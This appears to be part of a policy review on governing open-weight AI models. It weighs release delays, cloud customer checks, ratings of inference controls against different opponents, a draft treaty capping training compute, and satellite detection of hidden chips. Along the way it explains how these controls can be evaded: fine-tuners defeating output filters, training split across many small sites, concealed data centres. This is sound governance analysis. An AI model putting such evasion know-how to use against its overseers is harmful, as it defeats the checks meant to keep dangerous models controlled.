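Delaying a model's release helps until another developer publishes one that is as good. If one company holds back a model for a year and a competitor publishes an equal one after five months, the delay is useful for only five months. Developers in both the United States and China publish strong open-weight models, so a rule in one country would mostly affect which company's model people download. Ansari cites Gomes's similar conclusion that restricting open weights without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

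The best argument for conditions on release is that a developer can publish a withheld model at any time but can't recall a published one. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. That justifies waiting for the results of good tests, but not withholding every model. The same reasoning applies to any model, so relying on it alone would keep all of them unpublished and harm people who rely on open weights for privacy, research or independence from a few companies.

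### Customer checks by cloud providers

Several researchers want cloud companies to find out who their customers are, as banks must. Ansari describes proposals by Heim and colleagues that would have these companies secure computing power, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules. This approach works well for training, because few customers need thousands of chips for months and each is easy to identify. It works less well for running a model, because millions of small requests arrive, mostly from other companies' software.

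Providers already collect some of the information such checks would need. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse. Google's cloud keeps the prompts and responses of certain powerful models, including Claude Fable, for 60 days. These practices apply when the provider runs the model. If a customer instead rents a bare server and loads downloaded weights onto it, the provider learns little more than the customer's name, payment and power use.

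Size limits can't easily fill this gap. The American rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 applies from a combined TPP of 12 million. Eight H100s, enough to run one copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a combined TPP of about 127,000, or about 1% of that threshold. A much lower limit would cover ordinary research groups and small businesses, and a customer could still spread the work across several providers.

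Reading individual requests would reveal more but would seriously intrude on users' privacy. Ansari thinks such monitoring is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and considers it unsettled whether European and American privacy law allows monitoring detailed enough to be useful. It could also drive some customers to run models at home, where no provider can see their requests.

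### Ansari's ratings of inference controls

*Beyond Training* is the most systematic attempt so far to judge which controls work once a model is running. Ansari used documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to rate twenty mechanisms on the four-step scale from the earlier hardware review. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

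| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | token counts, customer identity, output filters, usage limits, account suspension |
| Near-term | 2 | proof that a model ran inside a sealed part of a chip |
| Requires R&D | 2 | mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer |
| Speculative | 1 | energy measurement for each request |

"Currently deployable" means only that a major provider sells the technical building blocks, not that a regulator could rely on them. Ansari therefore also judged each mechanism against four kinds of opponent (the developer, the company running the model, a user, and someone who fine-tunes it) at three levels of ability.

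| Opponent | Adequate | Partial or inadequate, or not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 | 7 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 | 14 |
| State acting as a user | 3 | 17 |
| State running the model itself | 0 | 20 |

Against a state that runs the model on its own machines, 17 mechanisms are inadequate and three are partial: sealed execution, signatures on an agent's actions, and usage limits. The partial rating for usage limits looks generous. Ansari reasons that a state still needs a commercial platform to reach a large scale, but a state with its own data centre and a downloaded model doesn't. The mechanisms are also weak against fine-tuners. Output filters that depend on the model fail once a moderately capable opponent can change its weights, although a separate filter on the provider's servers can keep working.

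Consumer machines are the largest gap. The ratings cover models that commercial providers serve, and Ansari treats a model on someone's own computer as a limit on that coverage, because no shared system could monitor it. The suggested fallback is to govern the hardware, but of the on-chip mechanisms researchers have proposed for consumer cards, only reporting with the owner's cooperation would reach cards already sold. Each approach relies on the other to cover home users, and neither has a working control for a person with one card and a downloaded model.

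### Treaties that cap training

Some researchers conclude that governments should prevent dangerous models from being made. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitors those above 10²² FLOP and restricts research that would make AI more capable with less compute. The treaty would cap additional training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, but people could keep using those models.

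Verification depends on finding the chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, would have to move to a monitored site within 120 days. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original definition had no memory limit, so someone could have split a secret training run among thousands of small sites, each just under the limit on computing power. In a simulation based on published experiments, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of such a run and requires five times as many sites. Nobody has tested training at that scale, so both figures are extrapolations.

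The limits are meant not to affect ordinary people. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Measured by TPP, it has 3 times the capacity of an RTX 4090 and 7 times that of an RTX 3090, though the RTX 5090 is closer to the H100. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip for later but allows it to include hardware that buyers can repurpose for AI. If gaming cards and Macs counted, the limits would apply to the following numbers of machines in one place.

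| Chip | Number that exceeds the computing limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 112 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 |
| M3 Ultra with 512 GB | about 250 | 3 |

Almost no household has 38 RTX 5090s, so the draft largely achieves its aim. But an internet café with 107 cards of 12 gigabytes each would exceed the memory limit, as would a film studio with three large Macs if the definition counted unified memory. The drafters would need an exception for such places, and an evader could then try to qualify for it.

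The draft would hardly affect what people run at home, because its 1,280-gigabyte limit is enough for the largest open-weight models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public. They aim only to prevent large modifications, which would leave small ones possible. One gaming card at 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second would take over ten years to reach the monitored level of 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens uses about a twenty-thousandth of that amount of compute.

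The proposal would face a greater problem if AI research continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that the clusters a government must monitor would shrink threefold each year. They warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, that it is "unclear" whether anyone could monitor them, and that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. At threefold a year, work that needs 48 RTX 4090s today would need only one in about three and a half years. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, this would take eleven months. The proposal restricts research to prevent such progress, but Scher described verifying those restrictions as one of its weak points.

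### Finding hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international limits on AI. It divides the task into keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips are monitored, and finding chips that are not. Four of the proposals give numbers: the MIRI draft, a "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

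| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Hardware that needs a licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | more than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s |

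A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would set the limit at about the size of the GPT-6 Astra run, while MIRI's limit would have ruled out Llama 3.1 405B. The limits differ because the groups disagree about how soon to expect danger. Koopmanschap and Barten take no position on where to set the limit and examine whether a government could enforce it. Monitored chips are the least difficult to control, because inspectors can switch off the power as a last resort. New chips come from a handful of factories. As the limits come down, enforcement fails first at finding hidden chips.

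A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 has cooling that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their detection threshold of 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They add that deliberate concealment may hide larger ones, and they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

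Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, 625 times MIRI's limit of 16. Scher compares an H100's power use with an average home's, so a site just over the limit would use about as much power as a small street. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and owners who obey the law, and Scher conceded that verifying small sites would be hard. Sales records are also incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million data-centre chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million could remain unaccounted for.

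Some proposals for governing AI through hardware leave out consumer cards, but acknowledge that better training methods will let more training run on them. Leaving them out is sound as long as a single card can't train a dangerous model. If one ever could, inspectors would have to find it among tens of millions of similar machines.

Verification technology is also incomplete. Ansari's earlier hardware review found that the proposals all depend on tools that don't yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. On-site inspectors can replace some of these tools at first, but they would need access that neither the US nor China is likely to grant today.

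A treaty would also get harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause while their stocks of chips keep growing. The more chips a cheating country has, the sooner it reaches the frozen frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. In one example, the agreement is worth keeping for both sides for 18.9 months. Matched safety research that each country can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The figures depend on the example, but the direction should hold wherever chips accumulate during a pause. Consumer cards barely affect how long the agreement stays worth keeping, because data-centre capacity is growing many times faster.

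### What each position assumes about time

People who disagree about open weights often disagree about how long an ability takes to spread from the first model that has it to one that runs on a gaming card. This now takes about a year, with plausible estimates from six to 14 months.

People who favor restricting weights have to assume that doing so can make this period much longer. It could, if every capable developer complied and nobody stole a model. Home users would then have to wait until a less careful group could afford to train its own. A group with a hundredth of the leader's computing budget would catch up in a little over four years if training costs fell threefold a year, but in just over one year if they fell 60-fold. The case for restriction is strongest for abilities that only one or two companies' models have, and weakest where several developers are close behind and one of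 them publishes its weights.

The case for keeping weights open depends on a year being long enough, or on the abilities that reach home computers not being dangerous enough to need more time. That is reasonable for most uses of today's small models. Open weights let people work without sending private documents to a company, let researchers examine a model directly, and keep a few firms or governments from deciding who may use AI. But the case gets harder to defend with each generation, because it has to hold for every model that anyone publishes, and a mistake can't be undone.

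Proposals to cap training assume that governments act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments could not verify that its owners had deleted it, so the controls would have to extend to running it. Barnett says this would mean monitoring even small clusters, and thinks a dangerous model could very probably run on a cluster too small for the treaty to cover. If the cap comes in time, the spread of models to home computers matters much less, because there is no dangerous model to spread. Capping training is the only position that offers an answer to abilities no defence can handle. It also requires the most from governments, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

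Investing in resilience means preparing on the assumption that the model will become available. Banks can tighten payment checks, software companies can fix flaws before attackers find them, and public health agencies can improve their ability to detect outbreaks. These measures work against stolen models, published models and models from countries that have signed no agreement. They are also the only measures that still help against small models already on people's computers, so they are needed under every other position too. The approach depends on defenders finishing within the year or so before the ability reaches home users, and sooner against attackers who can rent a server.

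Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, will stay cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defences eventually succeed, they expect a period in which models can attack systems that nobody has secured. Both objections are serious, but they apply to some dangers much more than others. A bank may be able to change its payment rules in a few months, while replacing a water utility's control systems may take years and building a stockpile of new medicines may take even longer.

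This suggests estimating how long the defence against each danger found in testing would take, and how long the ability would take to reach a gaming card. If the defence takes three months and the ability takes twelve, a developer can reasonably publish after warning the people who need to prepare. If the defence takes five years, delaying publication by a year doesn't solve the problem, and the choice is between keeping the weights closed for as long as that works and not training the model. The estimate will often be poor, particularly for dangers nobody has seen yet. But it has to be made before the weights are published, because afterwards only the defence can still change.
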